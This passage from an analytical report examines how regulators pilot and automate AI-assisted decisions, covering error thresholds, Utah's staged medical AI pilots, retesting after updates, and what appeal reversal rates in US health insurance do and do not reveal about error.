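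The agency's appeals office also built a model that predicted which claimants would win benefits. The office hid the predictions from the people deciding the claims to avoid influencing them, which resembles shadow mode. But it generally moved the likely winners to the front of the queue, so a claimant with a low score could wait longer. The model predicted that about 10% of cases would succeed, when the average for fully favourable decisions was 2.5% to 3%. That error did little harm in sorting a queue, but it would have been serious in a system that granted claims. In a true shadow test, the predictions would not affect the schedule or be shown to the officers.

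### New Zealand's "iterative unleashing"

The Ministry for Regulation advises New Zealand's regulators to adopt AI through "iterative unleashing", a term from the researcher Kate Conroy. A regulator starts with a small, low-risk task whose output is easy to check, such as finding themes in public submissions. It watches what happens, stays able to pause or stop without disrupting its main work, and applies the lessons to the next pilot. The Ministry tells regulators to treat ending an unsuccessful pilot as a sign that the process is working.

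This is good advice about limiting harm, and a written commitment to stop might have made Amsterdam's decision less awkward. However, the guidance says regulators should expand only after they have shown that a tool is valuable and its safeguards are working, without giving a sample size, error limit or method of comparison. Success at sorting submissions is also weak evidence that the same software can assess a fire plan, so each new task needs its own test.

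The Ministry's case studies have the same gap, since neither reports how often the software's answers were wrong. The Department of Conservation's search tool for permit advisers went live in June 2025. About 30 of a possible 80 to 100 staff use it repeatedly, and they say it saves time. Hutt City Council, which uses AI to summarise and sort documents, assumed it would save each person about 30 minutes a day and tracked progress through usage data and surveys. Leaving out error rates is tolerable for a search tool that links to the original rule, because the adviser can check the answer, but it would not be for software that recommends refusals.

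The published accounts of Smart Check and Insight give no numerical pass mark. Canada's impact scores and the 6% error threshold for US food benefits don't define when a permit office's software has passed a pilot.

An office that sets its own limit must specify whether the limit applies to the observed error rate or to the upper bound. Suppose it promises to wrongly refuse fewer than 2% of qualified applicants, and the pilot finds five wrongful refusals among 300. The observed rate of 1.7% is within the limit, but the 95% upper bound is about 3.5%, which exceeds it.

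## Moving from advice to automated decisions

Once its software has met the limits set for the pilot, a regulator still has to choose which decisions to automate. It can select them by type of case, by the software's confidence or by outcome. It can also move the officer's check from before the decision to after it. Each of these options needs its own evidence from the advisory stage, and none can be fully tested before live use.

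### Choosing what to hand over

The permit office might begin by automating one type of case, such as renewals in which the operator reports no change. It would need the error rate for those renewals alone, so the pilot must include enough of them to measure it. Even a large pilot can't show whether the operator's report is true. If a yard has started taking batteries without declaring it, the software will treat the case as simple, and senior officers who set reference decisions from the same form will agree.

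Many models attach a confidence score to each output, so the office could let the software decide cases alone when the score is above a cut-off. The office can check the scores in shadow mode, where about 95% of the recommendations scored at about 95% should match the reference decisions. It should choose the cut-off on half of its pilot cases and test it on the other half, because the cut-off will look better than it is on the cases used to choose it.

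It should also look at the cases that a lower cut-off would add. Suppose a high cut-off automates 6,000 of 10,000 applications with 30 errors, and a lower one automates 8,500 with 170. The overall error rate rises from 0.5% to 2%, but the extra 2,500 applications contain 140 errors, a rate of 5.6%. Unfamiliar cases remain a risk at any cut-off. Software that has never processed an application involving a fire wall may give a very high score to its conclusion that Tern's stacks are too close to the boundary.

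Under approve-only automation, the software grants some applications and officers decide the rest, so a person considers every refusal. Canada has used a version of this to triage visa applications, whereas Robodebt automated the adverse decisions. The office needs to know what share of the software's proposed grants are wrong, which it can learn from reference decisions on a random sample of them. The pilot won't show how applicants respond once they work out which answers produce an instant permit. It also won't show how officers respond to a queue made up only of files the software did not approve. The lack of an automatic approval is itself a hint to refuse, even if the screen shows no recommendation.

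Finally, the office can let decisions take effect before a person reviews them, checking every case at first and later only a sample. A low error rate under prior review supports this step, but it doesn't measure how much harm an error does before someone finds it, or whether officers will correct it. An officer in advisory mode can easily reject a bad recommendation, but once the permit has gone out, she has to revoke it from a yard that may already have hired staff.

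### Thirty wrongful grants

Suppose a regulator receives 10,000 applications a year and adopts approve-only automation. The software grants 6,000 of them, 30 (0.5%) wrongly, and officers decide the other 4,000.

If these are fishing permits and each takes an officer six minutes, automation saves 600 hours. At £40 an hour, that is £24,000, or £800 for each of the 30 wrongful grants. A wrongful permit might go to someone who claimed a discount he wasn't due, or whose ban had a month left to run. If each mistake costs £50 on average, the total is £1,500, and the regulator should automate.

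If the 10,000 applications are for hazardous site licences, each might take 20 hours, and automation would save £4.8 million. If one wrongly licensed site in 100 has an accident costing £50 million, each wrongful grant has an expected cost of £500,000. Thirty wrongful grants would then cost £15 million, more than three times the saving. Few regulators receive 10,000 such applications, but the comparison per licence is the same at any volume.

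Officers make mistakes too, so the full condition for automating is:

saving per file > (software's wrongful grant rate − officers' wrongful grant rate) × cost of a wrongful grant

If officers would have wrongly granted 20 of the same 6,000 licences, automation adds only ten wrongly granted licences. The extra harm at hazardous sites falls to £5 million, close to the £4.8 million saved. A regulator that has never measured its officers' errors therefore can't tell whether the extra harm from automation would far exceed the savings or roughly equal them.

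The 0.5% is also uncertain. If a pilot found three wrongful grants in a sample of 600, the estimate would be 0.5%, but the 95% upper bound would be about 1.3%, or 78 wrongful grants a year. That many mistakes would still cost only £3,900 for fishing permits, but £39 million for hazardous sites. The regulator can therefore automate the fishing permits on fairly weak evidence. The decision about hazardous sites depends mostly on the chance and cost of an accident, and even a large pilot would provide little evidence about either.

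The regulator could also keep its officers and spread the 600 hours saved on fishing permits over the remaining 4,000 applications. Each would get nine more minutes. If the extra time prevented one wrong decision per 100 applications, it would prevent 40, more than the 30 that automation let through.

### Staged release in Utah

Utah has published unusually detailed rules for reducing human review of medical AI in stages. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and its Division of Professional Licensing, which licenses doctors, sign agreements with companies that want to test AI. The division promises not to enforce certain rules for up to 12 months against a company that keeps to the terms. According to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), the state agreed in the first of these agreements not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against the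 developer.

The AI under these agreements makes clinical decisions, such as whether a patient gets another 90 days of blood pressure tablets. Officials made the regulator's own decision, which was to allow the trial. A patient the software turns down can also see a doctor, whereas Tern has only one regulator. But the agreements specify how many checked cases justify checking fewer, which a permit office would also have to decide.

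The first company, Doctronic, renews existing prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, sets out three phases and lists what Doctronic must measure in each, including how often physicians agree with the AI. It sets no pass mark for any of these measures, but later agreements do. The office gives two numerical thresholds for Legion Health, which renews psychiatric drugs under an agreement that TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* dates to mid-March 2026.

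Nolla Health's app goes further by starting new treatment for acne. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) gives Nolla's thresholds, and HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) gives Nolla's case counts. A "hard stop" is a condition, such as pregnancy, that must block the prescription or send the patient to a physician.

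| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's task | Renew about 190 common drugs | Renew psychiatric maintenance drugs | Start and renew acne creams and gels |
| Physicians check every case before issue | First 250 patients | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
| Physicians check every case after issue | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Next 400 patients |
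| Physicians check a sample | 5–10% a month | Random monthly sample | At least 10% a month |
| Required agreement with physicians | No figure | Over 98%, then over 99% | At least 95%, with no missed hard stops |

The state has since tightened Doctronic's first phase. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medications must now reach 250 prescriptions, and the office must approve the move to the second phase. The original rule allowed just over one patient per drug. If the groups match the nine classes in the agreement's drug list, the first phase now needs at least 2,250 prescriptions. The state also removed the drugs butalbital and flecainide.

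Utah approved two more pilots alongside Nolla's in October 2026. August AI refills prescriptions for chronic conditions, and Expect Fitness plans pelvic floor therapy. Both need written approval before they reduce human review. The office also selects pilots by case type. Its director, Zach Boyd, calls acne very common and comparatively low risk in KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026).

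Doctronic must report every month how many renewals its AI accepted and denied, how many of each were reviewed by physicians, and how often the physicians agreed with the AI. It must report agreement rates separately for acceptances and denials, which would reveal a system that approves nearly everyone. It must also report complaints and any harm it learns of, and include a random sample of successful and unsuccessful cases.

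### What the thresholds can detect

Legion's two thresholds work well together. Suppose physicians would dispute 3% of the system's recommendations. It would have about a 13% chance of exceeding 98% agreement over the first 250 cases by luck, but almost no chance of exceeding 99% over the next 1,000. However, physicians check those 1,000 only after the renewals are issued, so by the time the system fails the second threshold, it will have issued around 30 renewals that physicians dispute.

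Nolla's rule of no missed hard stops is less strict than it sounds. If only ten of the first 100 patients have a condition that should trigger a stop, the true miss rate could still be as high as 26% even if all ten are caught. Testing with invented patients who have known exclusions would be a far better check than waiting for real ones, and the office says that outside auditors stress-test the guardrails.

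Doctronic's early agreement rate depends on how agreement is counted. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. A second physician then reviewed the disputed cases, which raised the share of recommended renewals that at least one physician considered appropriate to 97%. This second review could only raise the rate, because no one rechecked the cases where the first physician had agreed. Neither rate would meet Legion's 98% threshold. The physicians also worked for Doctronic, although the state has started an independent review.

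The physicians judged each renewal on information that the AI had gathered. If it failed to ask about dizziness, for example, they would have had no reason to disagree with its decision. This limits how far the results address the concerns of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which asked the state in April to suspend the pilot. The board had learned of the agreement to run it only once the system was live, and argued that each refill requires a fresh clinical assessment. The American College of Physicians wrote to the board's chair that agreement rates alone don't establish that the tool is safe for independent use. In a stronger test, physicians would interview a random sample of patients without seeing the AI's notes, and their decisions would then be compared with the AI's.

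The state declined to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) noted that a physician still approved every renewal and that the state could modify or cancel the pilot if it did not meet its safety benchmarks. That is a good answer for the first phase, but the board's objection applies most to the later phases. The department replied that the AI must do a full assessment in every phase, which is the claim the interviews would test. Relations have since improved. The board now has a working group that meets with the AI office, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews of Nolla's prescriptions.

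About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* recorded no serious safety incidents. It also recorded no robust evidence of benefits, because the office had scheduled most measurements of benefits for later phases. The state may therefore have to decide whether to relax review without yet being able to compare the time saved with the harm done.

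### The "limiting factor" at the US Department of Transportation

In 2026 Ankur Saini, chief technology officer for several units of the US Department of Transportation, argued for removing people from some of this work altogether. In FedScoop's *DOT considers taking humans out of the AI loop*, he says that if people stay in the loop, "your human will always be your limiting factor". One of his units oversees lorry and bus companies. It handles about 500,000 inspections a year, for around 7 million drivers, and believes that many fraudulent carriers escape detection.

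Officials at other agencies disagreed. Melody Bell of the Department of Energy said her organisation would always keep people involved, and Tiffany Swygert of the agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid said its work was too complex for AI to replace humans. In these remarks, neither addressed the point about capacity. If no officer will ever look at most carriers, those carriers will often go unchecked unless the check is automated.

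Saini's proposal is also milder than his slogan. The AI would take over low-risk tasks such as asking carriers for documents, which is an inquiry rather than a determination. Saini accepts that the government must be able to explain its decisions.

But if the department automates only the inquiries, the number of investigators will still limit how many frauds it can prove. Suppose its software sends 50,000 requests and one reply in ten looks suspicious. At four hours each, the 5,000 suspicious replies would take 20,000 hours to investigate, or about 13 full-time staff for a year. The better leads would be worthwhile, but the department would need more investigators to use them. To remove the human limit completely, it would have to automate the sanctions as well, and increasing capacity is not a good enough reason alone to do that.

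FedScoop's opinion piece *Just having a 'human in the loop' is not AI governance* raises the question of who has the power to suspend a system, since a reviewer may lack the time, information or authority to challenge it. Saini could accept this point and still remove the reviewer from each case, as long as a named official could switch the software off and had the evidence to know when to do so.

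### Retesting after a change

A pilot's results apply to the version of the software that the regulator tested. Doctronic's physicians thought that 31% of the cases the AI had declined to renew were overly cautious escalations, and its co-chief executive told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. Of every 1,000 requests, the AI declined about 280, so roughly 87 were overly cautious. The software did not distinguish these from the other 193, which it correctly declined, so a looser setting will probably approve some of those too.

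Doctronic's agreement allows for regular updates, but its phases count patients from the start of the pilot, not from the latest update. Under the original count, a company that changed its model after patient 240 would have needed only ten more patients to finish the first phase.

A permit office could keep a set of past applications with reference decisions and test each new version of its system on them before release. If the new version changes the outcome in 60 of 2,000 cases, the office can see whether those changes correct more errors than they introduce. It would need to check individual outcomes as well as overall accuracy, because an update could leave the error rate the same and still change who gets a permit. The two admissions models that Lee and colleagues compared were about equally accurate but often ranked the same applicant differently.

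The test set will become outdated as rules and applicants change, and a vendor that has seen it can tune the software to it. After a large change to the software, such as a new underlying model, the office should therefore run it in shadow mode again on current applications. If officers still review some of the output, the office also needs to measure again how well they review it. The contract must require the vendor to announce updates, or the office may not know that it needs to retest.

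### Going back to human review

Nolla and Expect Fitness must report a severe adverse event to the state within 24 hours. Such a report pauses the AI's independent decisions and returns every case to human review. In all the pilots, a company that misses a benchmark cannot advance to lighter review.

A rule triggered by harm suits medicine better than most licensing, because a patient may react to a drug within days while a badly sited waste yard may not catch fire for years. A permit office would have to rely more on sampling. Suppose its software grants 500 permits a month, officers check 10% of them, and an unannounced update raises the wrongful grant rate from 0.5% to 3%. If the office reverts to human review whenever it finds two or more wrongful grants in the month's 50 checks, it has a 44% chance of reverting in the first month and an 83% chance within three. Software left running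 for all three months would issue about 45 wrongful permits. At the old error rate, the same rule would cause a false alarm in about 3% of months. A regulator with few cases should check a larger share of them, because a 10% sample would be too small to detect much.

The office also needs to keep enough officers to handle every application if the software is switched off. The permit office described earlier receives 1,000 applications a week and has four officers, who can spend six minutes on each. If it automates 600 applications and lets two officers go, the other two have seven and a half minutes for each remaining file. But if it then has to switch the software off, they can decide only 500 applications a week at six minutes each, and the backlog grows by 500 a week. Managers facing that backlog will be slow to admit that the software has failed.

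### Officers who see only the hard cases

Automation also changes the work of the officers who remain. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 applicants in the earlier example do not qualify. The software wrongly approves 30 of them, so the officers' 4,000 files contain the other 470. The share of unqualified applicants in the files officers see rises from 5% to almost 12%. Officers may grow more suspicious of everyone, and new recruits can no longer use simple files to learn what an ordinary application looks like.

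Once software decides the easy cases, officers' results will look worse even if their judgement hasn't changed. If officers get 2% of easy cases wrong and 10% of hard ones, their overall error rate is 5.2% when 60% of their cases are easy, and 10% when only the hard ones are left. A manager could mistake this for a decline in skill and use it to justify automating more.

Officers' skills may also decline. Bainbridge, whose irony of automation Green cites, also observed that people lose skills they no longer practise and then need them when the machine fails. A permit officer who had not judged a routine application for two years would have to rely on those weakened skills when the office switched the software off.

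The regulator can reduce these problems by sending officers a random 5% of the applications that qualify for automatic approval, unmarked and mixed in with the rest. In the fishing permit example, this means 300 files and 30 hours of work a year. Officers would have less reason to assume that every file in the queue is suspect, and the office could keep comparing their decisions with the software's on the same kind of case. This may not give officers enough practice. With four officers, each would decide about 75 routine files a year, and the regulator would have to test whether that keeps them competent to take back the other 5,700.

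## What reversal rates measure and what they miss

Once software is advising on live cases or deciding them, appeals provide evidence about it at little extra cost, but the figures are easy to misuse. If an office issues 10,000 refusals, 200 applicants appeal and 160 win, the office can claim that appeals have found fault with only 1.6% of its refusals, while a critic can reply that 80% of appeals succeed. Both figures are correct, but neither shows how many of the 10,000 refusals were wrong.

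### Overrides, internal reviews and external appeals

Suppose the permit office's software recommends refusal in 10,500 cases. Officers reject 500 of those recommendations and issue 10,000 refusals. Then 200 applicants ask for an internal review by another officer at the same office, and 120 win. Of the 80 who lose, 60 make an external appeal to an independent tribunal, and 40 win.

| Figure | Number | Out of | Rate |
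|---|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 500 rejected recommendations | 10,500 recommendations to refuse | 4.8% |
| Challenge rate | 200 contested refusals | 10,000 refusals | 2% |
| Reversal rate on internal review | 120 changed refusals | 200 reviews | 60% |
| Reversal rate on external appeal | 40 changed refusals | 60 appeals | 67% |
| Reversal rate overall | 160 changed refusals | 200 contested refusals | 80% |

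The rate at which people overturned the AI could defensibly be reported as 4.8%, 60%, 67% or 80%. The override rate covers recommendations that never reached an applicant. The external rate excludes everyone who won at the internal stage or gave up after it, so it describes 60 unusually persistent applicants.

Appeal bodies also differ in which cases they count. The US Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Appeals Reversal Rates* defines the rate as the percentage of cases heard that end in the appellant's favour. If the permit office conceded 30 of the 60 external appeals before a hearing, and the tribunal then found for ten of the other 30 appellants, the rate on cases heard would be 33%, although 40 of the 60 appellants got their permits.

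### How much error could there be?

Let a be the share of refusals that applicants challenge, and r the share of challenged refusals that a review or appeal changes. As a share of all refusals,

known reversals = a × r

With a = 2% and r = 80%, this is 1.6%, or 160 of the 10,000. Assume for now that review is always right, so the 160 were wrong and the other 40 challenged refusals were correct. Nobody has checked the remaining 9,800. If all of them are correct, the true error rate is 1.6%. If all of them are wrong, 9,960 refusals are wrong and the rate is 99.6%. In general,

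a × r ≤ true error rate ≤ a × r + (1 − a)

The distance between the two bounds is 1 − a, so it depends only on the share of people who challenge. A change in the reversal rate moves both bounds by the same amount.

The upper bound is far-fetched because it requires all 40 correctly refused applicants to have challenged, but only 160 of the 9,960 wrongly refused ones. People with a good case probably challenge more often than people without one. If wrongly refused applicants are at least as likely to challenge as correctly refused ones, wrong refusals are at least as common among challenged cases as among all refusals, so the true error rate can't exceed r, which is 80%.

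That still leaves a range of 1.6% to 80%, and the assumption can fail. A large waste company with in-house lawyers may contest every refusal, while a sole trader whose application shows a fire wall on page 14 may look for other work instead of contesting the refusal.

### Auditing the refusals nobody contested

A random audit, a fresh review of decisions drawn at random, can fill the gap. The office needs to sample only the 9,800 unchallenged refusals, since review has covered the rest. If u is the share of them that the auditors find wrong,

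true error rate ≈ a × r + (1 − a) × u

If u is 5%, the estimate is 1.6% + 98% × 5%, or 6.5%. That would mean about 650 refusals were wrong and appeals corrected about a quarter of them.

The audit can be small. If auditors check 400 files and find 20 wrong refusals, a 95% interval for the overall error rate runs from roughly 4.6% to 9%. A careful reading takes 21 minutes per file in this office, so checking 400 files would take 140 hours. Even 100 files with five wrong refusals would give a range of about 3% to 13%, which is much narrower than 1.6% to 99.6%.

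Auditors should work blind, as senior officers do when they set reference decisions. If the sample contains only refusals, auditors know the outcome before they start, so the office can mix in some grants, which it needs to audit anyway. Auditors also see only what is in the file, so phoning some applicants in the sample would help.

### Reversals without errors, and errors without reversals

Real reviewers are not always right, and they change decisions for reasons other than an error by the first officer. Tern might send an engineer's certificate for the fire wall only after the refusal. The review would then change the outcome even though the officer was right on the papers she had. A second officer might also judge an acceptable risk differently where the law allows either view. Agencies also concede cases that would cost more to defend than they are worth, such as a £100 fine that would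 require a £2,000 hearing.

Suppose that 50 of the office's 160 reversals rested on new documents, 30 on differing judgement and 20 on convenience. Then only 60 were errors on the original file, so the lower bound falls from 1.6% to 0.6%. The office can work this out only if reviewers record why they changed each decision. The other 100 reversals can still be useful. If 50 applicants forgot the same certificate, the application form probably doesn't ask for it clearly.

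Few reversals may only mean that few people challenge decisions or that review is weak. Some tribunals, for example, ask only whether a decision was reasonable, and a wrong decision can still be reasonable. AJMC's *How Often Do Health Insurers Deny Doctor-Recommended Care?* (2026) reports on a survey of working-age Americans with private insurance in which nearly half of the affected patients never appealed. Cost is one reason. *Variation in medical claim denials* cites a study in which appealing cost roughly half as much as the revenue at stake.

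A reversal may also change nothing for other people with the same problem. Australia's Robodebt scheme continued after tribunal members had rejected its method in individual cases.

Wrongly granted licences rarely appear in these figures, because hardly anyone contests them. If the permit office also issued 40,000 grants and 1% were wrong, it would have 400 wrongful grants and perhaps no appeals against them. Those grants could be worse for the public than the 650 wrongful refusals. Unemployment benefits are an exception, because a former employer can contest a claim that the state approved. The Department of Labor sensibly reports employers' appeals separately from claimants' appeals, since a combined rate would mix wrongful approvals with wrongful denials.

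### US health coverage

The most plentiful figures on refusals and appeals come from American health insurance. Insurers often require prior authorization, which means a doctor must get approval before the insurer will pay for certain care. Most of the organisations that make these decisions are private companies that save money when they deny care, so their error rates are a poor guide to a permit office's. Most of the figures also combine decisions made with AI and those made without it. They are useful here mainly for testing the reasoning.

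The largest set covers Medicare Advantage, the private plans that contract with Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people. KFF, a health research organisation, reports in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) that insurers denied 4.1 million requests in full or in part in 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of those denials to the insurer, which changed 80.7% of the decisions appealed. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* covers plans that individuals buy under the Affordable Care Act, where the denials mostly concern bills for care already given. The last two columns below apply the formulas to KFF's figures.

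| Programme | Denials appealed | Appeals that changed the denial | Known reversals as a share of denials | Highest possible error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% | 97.8% |
| Traditional Medicare, 2022 | 6.4% | 28.7% | 1.8% | 95.4% |
| Traditional Medicare, ambulance transport only | 19.6% | 26.3% | 5.2% | 85.6% |
| Traditional Medicare, medical equipment only | 1.5% | 63.9% | 1.0% | 99.5% |
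| Marketplace plans, 2024 | Under 1% | 34% | Under 0.4% | Over 99% |

Medical equipment has more than twice the reversal rate of ambulance transport but only a fifth as many known reversals per denial. An investigator would therefore choose a different service to examine first depending on the measure used, and neither measure shows which service has more wrongful denials.

An external appeal rate can cover very few denials. In the Marketplace figures, fewer than 100 of every 10,000 denials lead to an internal appeal. Insurers uphold about 66% of the appealed denials, and patients take around 4% of those upheld to an external reviewer, which is fewer than three cases.

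KFF suggests that some Medicare Advantage reversals happen because the first request lacked a document. It also counts partial changes as reversals, such as when an insurer first approves 10 of 14 therapy sessions and then allows 12.

Some of the denials nobody appealed may have been wrong. Between 2019 and 2024, the share of denials that people appealed rose from 7.5% to 11.5%, but the reversal rate stayed above 80% every year. If people had been appealing only the strongest cases in 2019, the extra appeals should have been weaker and the reversal rate should have dropped. This evidence is only suggestive, because federal rules and insurers' practices also changed over the period.

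### A random audit of Medicare Advantage

Better evidence comes from federal auditors. *Follow the Cuts in American Healthcare From 2001 to 2026* reports that the inspector general of the US health department drew a random sample of denials that 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage organisations issued in one week of 2019. The paper also reports that 13% of the denied prior authorization requests and 18% of the denied payment requests met Medicare's coverage rules.

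In the same year, patients and doctors appealed 7.5% of prior authorization denials and won more than 80% of those appeals, so known reversals were just over 6% of denials. The reversal rate was far higher than the programme's 13% error rate across all denials. Even if every reversal corrected a real error, appeals left about half of the wrongful denials in place. The share left uncorrected was probably higher, because some successful appeals relied on documents the insurer had not seen when it issued the denial.

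The audit covered one week and only the larger organisations, so the comparison is rough. It also wasn't a test of AI. The causes the auditors listed include mistakes by human reviewers, system errors, clinical criteria that Medicare doesn't use and demands for unnecessary documents.

### Rising reversals in New York

In 2026, Joseph Dov Bruch and colleagues published a research letter in *JAMA Internal Medicine* on 51,394 external appeals that New York State closed between May 2019 and December 2025. Independent reviewers overturned 46.7% of the insurers' denials, according to MHANYS's *Huge rates of insurance denials get overturned by independent review experts*. The annual overturn rate rose from 38% in 2019 to almost 53% in 2025, Healthcare Dive reported, and rates for individual insurers ranged from about 36% to 85%.

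The study can't show whether AI caused the rise, though insurers adopted more of it over those years, because it did not examine why reviewers overturned denials. It also had no data on all the denials in the state, so nobody can calculate the challenge rate from it. The cases it covered had already been through an initial denial and an internal appeal.

A change in the mix of cases could explain some of the rise in the reversal rate. Reviewers overturned 78.4% of the 6,469 denials of home health care, compared with about 42% of all other denials. If home care had grown from 5% to 25% of appeals and nothing else had changed, the overall rate would have risen from 44% to 51%. The actual mix may have changed less. Reviewers may also have become more generous, patients may have chosen better cases to appeal, or insurers may have made more mistakes.

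An earlier study found that reviewers in four states overturned 46% of 51,236 denials between 2019 and 2023. Becker's *Health plans losing nearly half of cases that reach independent medical review* notes that 33,259 of those cases came from New York, so many of the same appeals probably appear in both studies, and the earlier one is not independent confirmation.

### The 90% claim about nH Predict

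The best-known error rate in this field comes from a lawsuit over UnitedHealth's nH Predict, a model that estimates how long a patient will need care, for instance in a nursing facility, after leaving hospital. In the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), patients and their families accuse the company of using it to deny care while knowing that the model "has a 90% error rate". They also claim that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal.

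The plaintiffs allege that over 90% of the denials patients appeal, either internally or before federal administrative law judges, are reversed. They allege this "upon information and belief", meaning that they believe it but do not claim to know it first-hand. The 0.2% appeal rate comes from a KFF analysis of Marketplace plans in 2021. In Medicare Advantage, the programme the lawsuit is about, the appeal rate for prior authorization denials was 7.5% in 2019 and is now over 11%.

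Taken at face value, the two numbers put known reversals at 0.18% of denials and the upper bound at 99.98%, a range consistent with either a terrible model or a very good one.

A 90% error rate among denials also wouldn't be the model's overall error rate, which would include approvals. If nH Predict assessed 1,000 patients and its output led to 100 denials, 90 of them wrong, and 900 correct approvals, it would have led to the wrong decision in 9% of cases. Measuring the model's accuracy would require clinicians to judge how much care a random sample of patients needed, without seeing its predictions.

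UnitedHealth denies using nH Predict for coverage determinations, according to Healthcare Dive. The plaintiffs allege that employees had to keep nursing facility stays within 1% of the days the model projected or face discipline. If that is true, the override rate would have been close to zero regardless of the model's accuracy. They also allege that after a patient won an appeal, the company immediately asked for new medical records and restarted the process. The appeal would then count as a reversal even if the patient soon faced another denial.

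In *Minnesota judge*, Hilton reports that the judge dismissed the negligence and consumer protection claims but let a breach-of-contract claim continue. In March 2026 the judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over internal records about the algorithm, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*. Those records could contain override rates and accuracy tests, which would be much more informative than the 90% figure. The parties were still arguing over the pleadings in August, as the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) shows.

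### Medicare's WISeR model

The WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) model is closer to a public regulator's use of AI. Since January 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, has used six technology companies to review requests for certain procedures in six states. According to CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), doctors can ask for approval before treating the patient, or treat first and wait for a review before payment. A licensed clinician must review every denial.

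How much the AI contributes is unclear. In a presentation to Ohio hospitals, Innovaccer, the vendor there, described tuning AI to find specific information in patients' charts. Think Global Health's *AI driven pilot program delays access to care for Americans* cites an engineer who claims that CMS employees make the final decisions. When the publication asked about denial rates, the vendors in Oklahoma and Texas referred it to CMS. *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot* (Olsen, 2026) reports that Democrats in Congress were still pressing CMS for more data in June.

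The American Academy of Sleep Medicine (AASM) summarises a newspaper analysis with early figures from Texas. Reviewers initially approved 62% of requests, rising to 84% after human review. If both figures describe the same requests, people approved 58% of those not approved at first (22 of every 38). This resembles an override rate, since the change apparently came before a final denial. It doesn't show how many of the 16% still not approved deserved approval.

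The strongest study so far measures how much care patients received. Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared the six states with the rest of the country before and after the launch. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports their finding that epidural steroid injections fell by 15.0% relative to the earlier level, and the other affected services by 19.5%. Neprash said they could not yet tell whether the lost care was wasteful or necessary. Appeals won't settle this either, because when a doctor stops requesting injections to avoid the paperwork, there is no denial to appeal. Refusal counts in licensing likewise leave out operators who never apply for a permit.

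Some patients may have had a denial without knowing it. Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, describes letters that CMS sent to four of the six vendors in the first three months. In Arizona, CMS had learned that the vendor Zyter had sent no decision letters to doctors or patients. Zyter replied that the faults were technical and did not affect its clinical reviews. Even if every review was correct, patients who received no letter can't be expected to appeal, so a low challenge rate in Arizona for those weeks would mean very little.

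### How to game a reversal target

If a regulator promises to keep its reversal rate below some figure, its managers can meet the target in several ways without making better decisions. The table starts from the permit office's 10,000 refusals, of which 650 are wrong.

| What the office does | Recorded challenges | Reversals | Reversal rate | Wrong refusals left standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 200 | 160 | 80% | 490 |
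| Quietly gives 100 likely winners their permits before logging an appeal | 100 | 60 | 60% | 490 |
| Logs 600 hopeless phone queries as appeals | 800 | 160 | 20% | 490 |
| Presses reviewers to uphold more, so they miss half the errors | 200 | 80 | 40% | 570 |
| Adds a long form that halves all challenges | 100 | 80 | 80% | 570 |
| Asks for missing documents before refusing, which prevents half the wrong refusals | 120 | 80 | 67% | 245 |

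Only the last change improves the decisions, and it lowers the reversal rate less than the three tricks listed above the long form. With the long form, the rate stays the same, but 80 more people lose permits they should have had. An office could also meet the target by granting doubtful applications, since nobody appeals against a grant.

A discount for paying a fine early can discourage challenges, just as a long appeal form can. Suppose Dunmore can settle its £8,000 fine for £4,000 by paying within 14 days and not contesting it. If Dunmore has a 40% chance of winning, contesting the fine costs £4,800 on average before legal fees, so it will probably pay. The regulator then receives one less challenge, even though the fine may well be wrong.

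WISeR vendors earn a share of the savings from denials, but CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* rules out payment for a denial overturned on resubmission or appeal. Suppose a vendor would earn $100 for a denial, and one in ten wrongful denials is overturned. A wrongful denial still earns the vendor $90 on average, before costs. To remove that gain, CMS would have to add a $900 penalty for each overturned denial. In general, if d is the chance that a wrongful denial is overturned, the penalty has to be at least the payment multiplied by (1 − d)/d.

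The advocacy newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered reports in *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used* that CMS's actuary warned that vendors had "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible". CMS does have other safeguards. It pays only once per patient for each service, makes vendors bear the cost of repeat reviews, cuts the pay of vendors with poor accuracy or slow decisions, and can end a vendor's contract. It also plans regular audits. These matter most because they can find wrongful denials that nobody appealed.

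### Measures a regulator could publish

The reversal rate is still worth publishing if it appears with the challenge rate, the raw counts and the stage of review. Suppose applicants challenge 2% of refusals before the office adopts AI and win 80% of the time, and afterwards they challenge 4% and win 50%. The reversal rate has fallen by 30 percentage points, but the number of reversals per 10,000 refusals has risen from 160 to 200. Decisions may be worse with the software, or a clearer refusal letter may have encouraged more people to appeal. An audit of unchallenged refusals from both periods would help distinguish these explanations.

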